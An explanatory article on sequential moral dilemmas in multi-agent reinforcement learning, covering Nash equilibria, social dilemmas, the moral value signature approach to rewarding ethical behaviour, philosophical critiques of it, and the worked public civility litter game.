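# Sequential moral dilemmas and ethically deficient Nash equilibria in multi-agent systems

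## Games over time, equilibria and social dilemmas

A sequential moral dilemma is a game played over many steps in which agents who each pursue their own reward can settle into stable behaviour that violates a moral value, even though they could behave in a way that respects it. Suppose two people walk along the same street every day and a piece of litter blocks one of them. The quickest way to clear the path is to shove the litter at the other walker, who may get hurt; pushing it to a wastebasket takes longer. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) used this example in *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas* to illustrate their definition, which builds on the theory of games played over time and the study of social dilemmas, in which individually rational choices leave everyone worse off than cooperation would.

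### Markov games and returns

A Markov game models several agents acting step by step in a shared environment. At every step the environment is in some state, which in the street example consists of the positions of the walkers and the litter. The agents choose their actions simultaneously, without knowing what the others will choose. A transition function then gives the probability of each possible next state, and each agent receives a numerical reward from its own reward function. The game is called "Markov" because the next state depends on the present state and actions but not on earlier ones.

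Game theorists usually call the same object a stochastic game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that translates between game theory and machine learning, lists its simplest cases. A stochastic game with one agent is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single decision-maker acting over time, and in a game with one state the agents play repeatedly with the same table of payoffs.

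A policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action in every state, and it may randomise. A joint policy lists one policy for each agent. The return of agent $i$ is the discounted sum of rewards it can expect from a joint policy $\pi$, starting in state $s$:

$$V^i_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r^i_{t+k+1} \;\middle|\; \pi,\ s_t = s\right]$$

Here $r^i_{t+k+1}$ is the reward that follows the agent's action at step $t+k$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the randomness in the transitions and policies. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.7$, the value Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose for the litter game, a reward of 10 counts for only 3.43 if it comes three steps after the first reward. At 0.99 it would count for 9.70. The subscript $\pi$ covers every agent's policy, so a walker cannot evaluate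 a plan without assuming something about what the other walker does.

### Best responses and Nash equilibria

Fix the policies of all agents but one. The others are now simply part of the environment, and the remaining agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process. A policy that gives it the highest return there is a best response. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent's policy is a best response to the others'. In symbols, with $\pi^{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except agent $i$, the joint policy $\pi_*$ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent $i$ and every state $s$,

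$$V^i_{(\pi^i_*,\, \pi^{-i}_*)}(s) = \max_{\pi^i} V^i_{(\pi^i,\, \pi^{-i}_*)}(s).$$

The condition concerns lone deviations only. Two agents may be in equilibrium even though both would gain if they changed course together.

Equilibria of this kind always exist in Markov games with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, as Fink and Takahashi each proved in 1964. The players may have to randomise. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. Whichever faces they choose, the loser would have done better by switching, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

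A game can also have several equilibria, some much better for the agents than others. Garrido-Merchán works through the "battle of the sexes", in which two people want to spend the evening together but one prefers the opera and the other football. Meeting at the opera gives the opera lover a payoff of 2 and the football fan 1, meeting at the football reverses these payoffs, and going to different places gives both 0. Both meetings are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each person goes to their own favourite with probability two thirds. They then miss each other five times in nine and average 2/3 each, less than the 1 they would get from meeting at the place they like less. An observer who knows only that agents have reached an equilibrium therefore knows little about how well they are doing and nothing about how they treat anyone.

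### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Each player either cooperates or defects, and the game's only equilibrium is bad for both. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses the payoffs below as its standard example, with the row player's payoff first.

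| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 from cooperating and 4 from defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Defecting is therefore a dominant policy, meaning that it is best for the agent whatever the other does. The game is symmetric, so defecting is also dominant for the column player. Both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

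From mutual cooperation, either player gains 1 by switching alone. From mutual defection, either player loses 1 by switching alone. Good intentions on one side do not help, since a lone cooperator gets 0. (Players who meet repeatedly and remember earlier rounds can sustain cooperation through reciprocity, but a single round gives them no means of doing so.)

In a 1998 review of research on social dilemmas, the sociologist Peter Kollock used the term "deficient equilibrium" for outcomes like mutual defection. Such an outcome is an equilibrium because nobody has a reason to change course alone, and it is deficient because some other outcome would leave everybody better off, measured by their own payoffs.

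### How agents learn their policies

A reinforcement-learning agent learns a policy by trial and error, without being given the transitions or rewards in advance. In Q-learning, a classic method, the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, it moves this estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a target, which is the reward $r$ plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the new state $s'$: $Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$. The update includes the agent's own reward but no other agent's. For example, if the old estimate is 4, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the new state is 10, $\gamma$ is 0.7 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, then the target is 1 + 7 = 8 and the new estimate is 6. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate,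 but occasionally tries a random one so that it keeps discovering alternatives. Over thousands of episodes, the value of a late reward spreads back to the earlier actions that led to it.

When several agents learn at once, each usually treats the others as part of the environment. This is correct as long as the others' policies stay fixed, but Garrido-Merchán points out that it fails whenever they are also learning. Each agent's problem then keeps changing, and the usual proof that Q-learning finds the best policy no longer applies. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether learners will reach a given Nash equilibrium.

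Experiments on social dilemmas mostly match what the prisoner's dilemma would suggest. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) reports that independent agents trained on individual rewards commonly reach poor collective outcomes. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found the same with language models. They used reinforcement learning to train several open models in three two-player dilemmas, with each agent trained on its own reward. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they removed the game's name and relabelled the actions A and B to make it harder for the models to rely on memorised accounts of it. The models were initially inclined to cooperate, but training reduced average rewards to the level of greedy play in all three games.

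### Social dilemmas played over time

In a payoff table, cooperation is a single choice. Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind objected that in real dilemmas people cooperate or defect through long sequences of actions, which they first have to learn to carry out. The labels "cooperative" and "selfish" therefore apply to a policy rather than to a single action, such as one step forward.

Their definition of a sequential social dilemma keeps the payoff table but fills it in differently. The researcher picks two sets of policies with no member in common, one that counts as cooperating and one that counts as defecting, and lets a policy from one set play against a policy from the same or the other set. The long-run returns give four numbers: $R$, the reward when both cooperate; $P$, the punishment when both defect; $S$, the "sucker" payoff of cooperating against a defector; and $T$, the temptation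 payoff of defecting against a cooperator. The Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if, from at least one state, these numbers satisfy four conditions:

1. $R > P$: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. $R > S$: mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
3. $2R > T + S$: mutual cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting and being exploited.
4. $T > R$ (greed) or $P > S$ (fear), or both.

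The prisoner's dilemma above satisfies the four inequalities with $R=3$, $P=1$, $S=0$ and $T=4$, and it contains both greed and fear. Greed without fear gives the game of Chicken, and fear without greed gives the Stag Hunt. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, and the only obstacle is that each player may doubt the other will cooperate. In Chicken, mutual defection is not an equilibrium. With the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues give ($R=3$, $P=0$, $S=1$, $T=4$), the only equilibrium that leaves both players worse off than mutual cooperation has each choosing at random with equal odds and earning 2 on average. The four inequalities therefore describe a conflict of incentives, but the equilibria have to be worked out separately.

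Leibo and colleagues applied the definition to two grid-world games, with agents that used a neural-network version of Q-learning and saw only part of the map. In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 each, and the apples grow back after a delay. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival for a while. Firing earns no reward itself, and its only use is to leave the shooter alone with the apples. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often where apples were scarce or removal lasted long, and less where apples were plentiful and removal was short. The researchers then took policies from the settings with little firing as cooperators and policies from the settings with frequent firing as defectors, played them against each other and averaged the results. Most of the settings that met the inequalities were prisoner's dilemmas. In Wolfpack, where two wolves chase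 a prey and both earn more if they are close together when it is caught, the same procedure produced all three types of game.

Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering, where the hard skill is hitting a moving rival, but more cooperative in Wolfpack, where the hard skill is hunting together. A payoff table cannot represent that difference, so the result is good evidence that the games' step-by-step structure matters.

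The definition's weak point is that it sorts policies into two sets. Cooperativeness comes in degrees, so the researcher has to choose a measure, such as how often an agent fires, and set thresholds on it. The later *Fairness over Equality* (2026) states the inequalities for each agent separately, which allows for players with unequal payoffs. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) replaces the two sets with the price of anarchy, which is the highest total return that any joint policy achieves divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. Any value over 1 indicates a social dilemma, and in the prisoner's dilemma above the value is 6 divided by 2, or 3.

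### Ways out, and what social dilemmas omit

Kollock divided solutions to social dilemmas into motivational, strategic and structural ones. Motivational solutions assume that people are not completely selfish. If each player in the prisoner's dilemma above cared about the other's payoff as much as their own, cooperating would be worth 6 against a cooperator and 4 against a defector, while defecting would be worth 4 and 2. Cooperation would then be the dominant policy. Strategic solutions assume selfish players and leave the game unchanged, but rely on players influencing each other, for instance by cooperating only with those who cooperate. Structural solutions change the rules. For example, a fine of 2 for every defection would cut the temptation payoff from 4 to 2 and the punishment payoff from 1 to −1, so selfish players would cooperate.

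Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose a structural solution and changed the agents' rewards. With artificial agents, structural and motivational solutions are hard to separate, because a designer who edits a reward function changes both the payoffs and the motive. The 2020 paper describes the agents in its modified game as having internalised the moral value.

But they needed a different account of the problem before they could apply any solution, because they found two things missing from sequential social dilemmas. The first is the idea that actions can matter as much as outcomes. Norms forbid some acts and require others, but the four inequalities compare only total returns. Two policies that earn the same returns look identical in the payoff table, even if one involves throwing litter at a passer-by.

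The second is that a society's values may require conduct that is not best for the agents themselves. In a social dilemma, the condition $R > P$ guarantees that everyone is better off when all cooperate than when all defect, but moral conduct has no such guarantee. In the litter game, both walkers earn slightly more when neither is civil than when both are, so if civility counts as cooperation, the game already fails the first inequality.

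## Writing a moral value as norms and scores

The payoffs of the litter game do not show which conduct is civil, so a designer has to specify the value of civility separately. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues do this with a moral value signature, which consists of a set of norms with penalties and a function that scores how praiseworthy or blameworthy an action is. They call it a "signature" to make clear that it is not meant to capture everything about a moral value. They wanted a workable model that agents could learn from.

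### Norms and the evaluation function

A norm has three elements, written $\langle c, \theta(a), p \rangle$. The condition $c$ lists the facts that must hold for the norm to apply. The operator $\theta$ obliges, permits or forbids the action $a$. The penalty $p$ is a positive number that an agent loses if it does not comply. The litter game has a single norm:

$$n_1 = \langle (\text{agent adjacent, litter in front}),\ \text{Forbidden}(\text{throw litter at agent}),\ p_1 \rangle$$

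The evaluation function $E(c,a)$ is positive if doing action $a$ in condition $c$ is praiseworthy, zero if it is neutral and negative if it is blameworthy. For civility, $E_{civ}$ is positive when a walker with litter in front of them pushes it into the wastebasket, negative when they throw it at an adjacent person, and zero otherwise. The signature of civility is the pair $\langle \{n_1\}, E_{civ} \rangle$.

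The two parts must be consistent. An action's score must be negative if a norm forbids the action, and zero or more if a norm permits or obliges it. This constraint applies only to actions that a norm covers, so a designer may give an action a negative score without writing a norm against it.

### Why there are two parts

*Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller philosophical account of the same idea and explains why the model includes more than norms, though norms alone would be simpler. Traditional moral theories treated good actions as obligatory, bad actions as forbidden, and all others as permitted. The philosophers J. O. Urmson (1958) and Roderick Chisholm (1963) drew attention to a fourth category, called supererogatory acts, which are good to do but not wrong to omit, such as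 charity.

Norms set the minimum for acceptable behaviour, and the evaluation function describes an ideal above it. In the litter game, a walker who waits until nobody is near and then pushes the litter aside breaks no norm. Taking the litter to the wastebasket is better, but nobody could demand it.

However, the definition of an ethically aligned policy blurs this distinction. An ethically aligned policy must earn the most praise possible, so the walker who only avoids hurting anyone does not follow such a policy. Ethical alignment therefore requires an act that the norms treat as optional. In the 2022 article, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues concede that their definition of ethical behaviour may seem too restrictive. They defend it as necessary for proving guarantees, and compare it to the assumption in game theory that rational players always maximise their utility.

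### From signature to reward

A learning agent needs numbers attached to states and actions, so the next step translates the signature into reward. A condition function $C(s)$ lists the facts that hold in state $s$. The penalty function $P^i_n(s,a^i)$ equals $p$ if norm $n$ applies in that state and agent $i$ either does what the norm forbids or fails to do what it obliges. Otherwise it is zero. The normative reward subtracts the penalties for all the norms, and the praise reward adds any positive score:

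$$R^i_N(s,a^i) = -\sum_{n} P^i_n(s,a^i), \qquad R^i_E(s,a^i) = \max\big(0,\ E(C(s),a^i)\big)$$

These two terms make up the moral reward. The agent's full reward is $R^i = R^i_0 + R^i_N + R^i_E$, where $R^i_0$ is its reward in the original game.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set both the penalty and the praise for civility at 10. A walker also loses 1 for each step that does not end at its destination. A walker with litter in front of it and another walker beside it receives the following rewards for one such step.

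| Action | Own reward | Normative reward | Praise reward | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Throw the litter at the other walker | −1 | −10 | 0 | −11 |
| Push it harmlessly aside | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Push it into the wastebasket | −1 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

In the original game, all three actions reduce the walker's reward by the same amount in that step. The harm of a throw appears only in the victim's reward, which falls by a further 3.

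The $\max$ in the praise reward turns negative scores into zero. Suppose a designer gives a score of −5 to leaving litter where the next passer-by will trip over it, but writes no norm against it. The normative reward is zero because no norm applies, and the praise reward is zero because the score is negative, so the agent gets the same reward as for a neutral act. Two forbidden acts with equal penalties also reduce the agent's reward by the same amount, even if one has a much worse score.

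The 2022 article defends the cut-off by arguing that punishing blameworthy but permitted acts would further restrict the agent's choices. The cut-off also saves work, because the designer needs to score only the acts that deserve praise. Agents therefore have an incentive to do good things that aren't required. But a designer who wants to discourage a bad act has to forbid it, because agents have no incentive to avoid bad acts that are permitted.

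### What the 2022 account changes

In 2022, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues simplified the numbers by setting the penalty for every violation to 1 and limiting scores to between −1 and 1. The consistency constraint no longer mentions permissions, so a norm may explicitly permit an act that has a negative score. An agent loses reward for neglecting an obligation only if the required action is available in that state. Uniform penalties don't reflect how serious a violation is, so throwing litter at someone and killing someone would carry the same penalty. This matters only for an agent that cannot avoid all violations.

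The article defines the moral reward as the sum of the normative and praise rewards, weighted equally, and proves that if at least one ethical policy exists, every policy that maximises the moral reward is ethical. The return from norms is at most zero, and the return from praise has a maximum. An ethical policy reaches both limits, so any other policy with the same total must also reach both.

The proof requires that an ethical policy exists. For example, suppose a robot can steal once, for a moral reward of −1, and then give away the proceeds in two acts of charity, each with a reward of 1. If it does not steal, it has nothing to give. With a discount factor of 0.7, stealing earns −1 + 0.7 + 0.49 = 0.19 and not stealing earns 0, so theft has the higher moral return. The theorem does not cover this case, because no policy is both free of violations and as charitable as possible.

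Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also assume that the norms of a value do not contradict each other. A sequential moral dilemma is therefore a conflict between an agent's own interests and a moral value, whereas philosophers usually use "moral dilemma" to mean a conflict between duties. For conflicts between duties, the 2022 article uses an argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He argues that a true dilemma has good arguments for every option, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a human would. This argument is of little help to a designer who cannot tell a true dilemma from a hard case that has a right answer.

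### Who decides what counts as civil

In both versions, the designer supplies the norms and scores. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues follow the philosopher Iason Gabriel in separating the ethical challenge of choosing a moral theory from the technical challenge of encoding it, and they work on the technical one. They do not rely on agents learning from human conduct, because agents may pick up people's habits, which may not be ethical, and this kind of learning leaves no explicit record of the moral considerations involved. For example, they want a rule that a robot sent to buy something must never steal it.

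Rigley et al. (2025), in *ME*, note that programmers commonly set moral rewards by hand and then tune them. Rigley et al. got better and more consistent results when they derived the rewards from mathematical models of ethics than when they programmed the reward functions by hand, though somebody still has to choose the model.

Dargasz (2025) discusses who should have that authority in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis at Saarland University. Letting any individual or group decide would impose their convictions on everyone else. Relying on public opinion would make a system legitimate only because it was popular, and might unknowingly commit its designers to ethical relativism. Dargasz suggests involving ethicists and starting from principles that many moral theories share, but does not claim to have solved the problem.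 The same problem applies to signatures, because the proofs take the norms and scores as given.

### Fairness, rights and single actions

The moral reward depends only on the current state and the agent's own action, whereas the agents' original rewards may also depend on what the others do in the same step and on what happens next. This form suits some moral ideas better than others. A right not to be hit can be written directly as a prohibition, and the right is absolute because an ethically aligned policy never breaks a norm. Shared duties fit less well. If one of two walkers ought to clear the litter, a norm can require whoever is nearer to do it, but it cannot include an exception for when the other walker is clearing it in the same step.

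Fairness usually concerns shares over time. Whether it is fair to take another apple depends on how many each person has had, and a norm can refer to this only if the state records it. A designer can add that record, but two counters that each run from 0 to 20 multiply the number of states by 441. The difficulty is therefore practical, at least where people agree on what to count. Adding up praise for each act causes a different problem, since an agent might keep taking litter out of the wastebasket to earn praise for putting it back.

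### Can moral reasons be rewards?

Dargasz objects to using reward to teach morality at all, because it presupposes that numbers can capture every morally relevant fact. It also commits the designer to consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong, or at least to theories that can be restated in consequentialist terms. Philosophers dispute whether every moral theory can be restated this way. The numbers also determine how conflicts between duties are resolved, without anyone having decided how they should be.

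The charge of consequentialism is partly right. A signature penalises acts regardless of their consequences, which is closer to an ethics of duty. But an agent that maximises a sum tries to keep the total penalty for its own violations low. Suppose it must break a norm either once now or twice later, one and two steps from now. With a penalty of 10 and a discount factor of 0.7, breaking it now incurs a penalty of 10 and waiting incurs 7 + 4.9 = 11.9, so the agent breaks it now. Many defenders of absolute duties would reject that calculation. In *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), who also use rewards in this way, describe their own stance as consequentialist and class later work by Rodriguez-Soto's group as a form of utilitarianism.

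Dargasz built an alternative, a reason-based agent, and compared it with the reward-trained agent of the 2022 method. In a small grid world, an agent has to deliver a package across a bridge. It might push people off the bridge, and people sometimes fall into the water and need rescuing. The reason-based agent learns rules that link facts to obligations, such as "someone is in the water, so rescue them", and learns which rules take priority when they conflict. A simulated moral judge corrects its reasoning case by case. For the reward-trained agent, pushing someone counts as a norm violation and rescuing someone counts as praiseworthy.

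The reward-trained agent behaved better. In 1,000 test episodes it made every delivery, pushed nobody off the bridge and rescued all 874 people who needed it. It had learned that it could wait a moment for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. The reason-based agent always put rescue first, so it occasionally pushed someone off. It also made fewer rescues, but mainly because it often finished its delivery, which ended the episode, before anyone fell in.

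The reason-based agent was easier to adapt. After Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, both agents did badly. The reward-trained agent rescued 61 of 791 people, and the reason-based agent rescued 99 of 396. To repair the reason-based agent, only its rescue module had to be retrained. The reward-trained agent needed a new moral weight, the number that multiplies its moral reward, and then complete retraining. On a larger map, computing that weight exceeded a two-hour limit.

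Fixed priorities also have a drawback, which Dargasz acknowledges. In a version where a collision had an even chance of pushing someone off the bridge and a person in the water had a 30% chance of drowning at each step, the reason-based agent pushed someone off in 450 of 1,000 trials and saved only 413 people. It could not take the odds into account. These experiments do not show that rewards produce worse conduct, at least in small worlds where designers can compute the weight. Dargasz's stronger argument is about control, because a designer can read and correct an order of priority, whereas a reward-trained agent's trade-offs emerge from the numbers and the layout of the map.

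Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) raise a related objection in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, which draws on the branch of philosophy that studies the structure of morality and other normative domains. The paper distinguishes several families of moral concepts, including right and wrong, which do not come in degrees, and good and bad, which do and leave room for a neutral middle. The two parts of a signature preserve this difference, but the reward does not, because it turns a prohibition into a penalty, which is a matter of degree. Knoks and Slavkovik argue that a reward cannot represent right or wrong because it comes in degrees. Those terms apply to a whole policy, or to an action that belongs to the best policy.

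Reasons are even harder to express as reward. The reasons for and against an act may be of different kinds, so adding them up makes little sense. Knoks and Slavkovik give the example of someone who must choose between keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner and saving a drowning child. Saving the child is right, but the promise still matters, which is why the person owes the friend an apology. If the rescue counted as 12 and the broken promise as −10, the agent would receive 2, the same reward it could get for a minor kindness. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an engineering reason to keep such considerations separate: agents that receive a separate reward for each may learn aligned behaviour that is difficult or impossible to obtain from a single number.

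Knoks and Slavkovik judge the work of Rodriguez-Soto's group more favourably than the other reward-based proposals they examine. They approve of the separate reward functions in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, a later paper by Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues that extends the approach to several ranked values. They object that the ranking is the same in every situation and that it treats the agent's own achievement as a moral value. Neither objection applies to the original signature, which describes one value and excludes the agent's own goals from it.

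The signature's modest aim answers part of this criticism. A model can work without reproducing the structure of moral reasons if it picks out the right behaviour, and designers can still inspect the norms and scores after the agent has learned from their sum. This answer is weaker when duties conflict or people disagree about the norms, because the right behaviour is then in dispute.

### Learning values from people's preferences

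Some researchers prefer to learn the numbers from people. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues argue that hand-written specifications risk misstating values. They use demonstrations of behaviour and comparisons between alternatives to infer what a value means in a given setting and how much weight each agent gives it. Demonstrations alone don't determine which reward function is right, because many different ones can explain the same behaviour.

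A companion study, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, works with a whole society. Its algorithm shows agents two complete courses of action and asks which better serves each value and which they prefer overall. From the answers it learns one reward function per value, which everyone shares, and several sets of weights, each for a group of agents with similar priorities. The model assumes that agents choose between courses of action $\tau$ and $\tau'$ with probability

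$$p(\tau \text{ preferred to } \tau') = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{e^{R(\tau)} + e^{R(\tau')}},$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward along $\tau$. If the totals are 2 and 1, the agent prefers the better course about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards and weights until these probabilities match the answers.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on simulated agents. In a firefighting scenario, 15 agents weighed professionalism against saving lives above all else. The learned model reproduced about 97% of their overall preferences on comparisons not used in training, and 95 to 97% of their judgements about each value. In a driving scenario with 28 agents and three values, the model matched 91% of overall preferences but only 75% of judgements about comfort. The method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ only in how much they care about it. That may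 be true of comfort on a bumpy road, but it is much less likely for fairness, because people often disagree about what fairness means.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues raised two objections to learning from human conduct. Asking about each value separately answers one of them, because it produces an explicit reward function for each named value. The other objection still applies, because people's preferences can be as unethical as their habits. The learned model also contains no norms. Every value is a quantity to trade against the others, so if a group gives safety a low enough weight, no rule prevents its car from endangering pedestrians to shorten a trip.

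## When a game counts as a sequential moral dilemma

Norms and scores apply to single actions, but an equilibrium consists of whole policies. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore define first when a policy respects a value, then when a game is one in which every agent can follow such a policy, and finally when self-interest can lead agents to policies that don't.

### From single actions to whole policies

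An agent's full reward is the sum of its own reward, the normative reward and the praise reward, so its return splits in the same way:

$$V^i = V^i_0 + V^i_N + V^i_E$$

Here $V^i_0$ is the agent's return in the original game, $V^i_N$ is the discounted sum of its penalties (never above zero), and $V^i_E$ is the discounted sum of its praise (never below zero). Separating these terms makes it possible to measure how well a policy serves the moral value without counting the agent's own success.

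A policy $\pi^i$ is norm-compliant if, in every state $s$,

$$V^i_{N,(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})}(s) = 0.$$

No normative reward is positive, so nothing can offset a penalty, and a total of zero means that the agent never incurs one. A walker who throws litter at somebody even once in a thousand encounters therefore does not comply.

A policy is praiseworthy if, in every state, it earns as much praise as any policy $\rho^i$ that the agent could have followed instead:

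$$V^i_{E,(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})}(s) = \max_{\rho^i} V^i_{E,(\rho^i,\pi^{-i})}(s).$$

Without this condition, a walker who never hurts anyone and never uses the wastebasket would count as fully civil. Because rewards are discounted, a walker can also fail the condition by acting late. At a discount factor of 0.7, a walker who puts the litter in the wastebasket one step later than they could have receives 7 instead of 10, which is below the maximum.

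An ethically aligned policy is both norm-compliant and praiseworthy, and a joint policy is ethically aligned if every agent's policy is. A single condition on the sum of $V^i_N$ and $V^i_E$, though simpler, would let an agent make up for a violation with good deeds, like the robot that steals to give to charity. Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez (2022), in *Building Multi-Agent Environments with Theoretical Guarantees on the Learning of Ethical Policies*, give this as their reason for keeping penalties and praise separate.

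A game is ethically attainable if it has at least one ethically aligned joint policy. Some games have none, such as a game with one state and one action, where that action breaks a norm. The definition of a dilemma requires ethical attainability because better incentives cannot help agents who have no way to act ethically.

Now let $\Pi_*$ be the set of all Nash equilibria of the original game, and $\Pi_v$ the set of all joint policies that are ethically aligned with the value $v$. The game is a sequential moral dilemma with respect to $v$ if and only if

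$$\Pi_* \not\subseteq \Pi_v \quad \text{and} \quad \Pi_v \neq \emptyset.$$

A game counts as a sequential moral dilemma when it is ethically attainable and at least one of its equilibria is not ethically aligned. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues adapt Kollock's term and call an equilibrium outside $\Pi_v$ ethically deficient. Such an equilibrium is bad by the standard of the signature, though the players may be content with their own payoffs.

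### What the definition lets in

One deficient equilibrium is enough to make a game a dilemma, even if the game also has an aligned equilibrium. Suppose two neighbours each have an old sofa to get rid of, and a norm forbids dumping sofas on the pavement. If they help each other carry the sofas to the tip, each gets 3. If both dump, each gets 1. If only one dumps, that neighbour gets 2 and the one who turned up to help gets 0. Mutual help and mutual dumping are both equilibria, because a neighbour who switched alone would drop from 3 to 2 in the first case and from 1 to 0 in the second. This game is a Stag Hunt, and it counts as a sequential moral dilemma even though both neighbours would rather help each other and might well do so without any change to their rewards.

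Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues introduce a sequential moral dilemma as a game in which agents who follow their own interests end up in a deficient equilibrium. Their formal definition requires only that such agents can end up in one, so it also covers games in which agents are indifferent between acting ethically and not. For example, if the wastebasket were so close that using it took no longer than throwing the litter at somebody, throwing would still be a best response, and an equilibrium in which both walkers throw would still exist. The definition is therefore useful for identifying games that can have a deficient outcome, but it does not measure how strongly the incentives favour that outcome.

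Whether a policy is aligned can also depend on what the other agents do, because they affect how much praise an agent can earn. For example, a heavy branch might lie across the street and take two people to lift, with an evaluation function that assigns praise for lifting when both walkers are there. If one walker always goes to the branch, the other can earn praise by joining in, so a policy of walking past is not aligned. If the first walker never goes, the other has no praise to earn, and walking past is aligned. Norm compliance does not depend on the other agents if it has to hold in every state, because the agent must then avoid every violation in each state regardless of who brought that state about.

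If both walk past, both are ethically aligned, because neither could have earned any praise by changing course alone. Like Nash equilibrium, the test for praise covers only one agent's alternatives at a time, so it does not count a failure that only joint action could have prevented. A designer can avoid this by also praising a walker who goes to the branch and waits, but has to notice the problem first.

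In their 2022 paper on multi-agent environments, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also made the requirement on norm violations relative to the other agents' policies. An ethical policy must achieve the highest $V^i_N$ available against those policies, and this maximum need not be zero. In the game whose only action breaks a norm, an agent that takes this action now counts as ethical because it cannot do better. The change helps where circumstances force an agent into a violation, but it also means that an "ethical" policy may break norms.

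### The public civility game

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call their litter example the public civility game. Two agents, L and R, cross a small grid side by side, and each needs three time steps, or ticks, to reach its goal if nothing is in the way. A piece of litter starts at random in one of six cells. In each tick an agent can move forward, left or right, or, if the litter is in front of it, push the litter in one of these directions. The agents cannot share a cell, but the litter can land in a cell where an agent is standing, which is how agents get hurt. An episode stands for one day and lasts at most 20 ticks.

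An agent earns 20 for reaching its goal and −1 for a tick that ends anywhere else. It loses a further 3 if the tick ends with the litter in its own cell. With a discount factor of 0.7, an agent that arrives on the third tick has a return of −1 − 0.7 + 0.49 × 20 = 8.10. If it arrives on the fourth, the return is −1 − 0.7 − 0.49 + 0.343 × 20 = 4.67, so arriving one tick later reduces its return by more than 40%.

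Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe three policies for an agent with litter in front of it. The unethical policy is to push the litter away at once, even at the other agent. The "regimented" policy, which complies with the norm, is to wait until the other agent is out of range and then push the litter aside. The ethical policy is to push the litter all the way to the nearest wastebasket. The returns below are for the ethical and unethical policies, averaged over the litter's six starting positions, with L's return first.

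| | R is ethical | R is unethical |
|---|---|---|
| **L is ethical** | 5.30, 5.30 | 4.37, 6.38 |
| **L is unethical** | 6.38, 4.37 | 5.45, 5.45 |

The figure of 6.38 is roughly the average of 8.10 and 4.67, as we would expect if the litter blocks an agent on half of all days and the agent takes one tick to push it away.

If R is ethical, L gets 5.30 from being ethical and 6.38 from being unethical. If R is unethical, L gets 4.37 from being ethical and 5.45 from being unethical. The unethical policy is better by 1.08 in both cases, so it is dominant for L and, by symmetry, for R. The only equilibrium in the table is therefore for both agents to be unethical. The game is a sequential moral dilemma because this equilibrium breaks the norm against throwing litter at people, even though an ethically aligned joint policy exists.

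The table does not quite prove this. It leaves out the regimented policy and every other policy an agent might follow, and it averages over starting positions, whereas a Nash equilibrium has to hold in every state. The experiments give the claim some support, since agents that learned from the original rewards ended up hurting each other.

### Why the payoffs hide the wrong

In the civility game's table, being unethical raises an agent's payoff by 1.08 and lowers the other's by 0.93, whatever the other does. Because the gain is slightly larger than the loss, both agents do better at the deficient equilibrium, with 5.45 each, than they would if both were ethical, with 5.30 each. In the standard prisoner's dilemma from the first section, defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 3, so both players do worse when both defect than when both cooperate.

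The total return is 10.60 if both agents are ethical, 10.75 if one is and 10.90 if neither is. An auditor who saw only the returns would conclude the agents had found the best outcome available. The price of anarchy, calculated from these four outcomes, is 1, the value for a game with no social dilemma.

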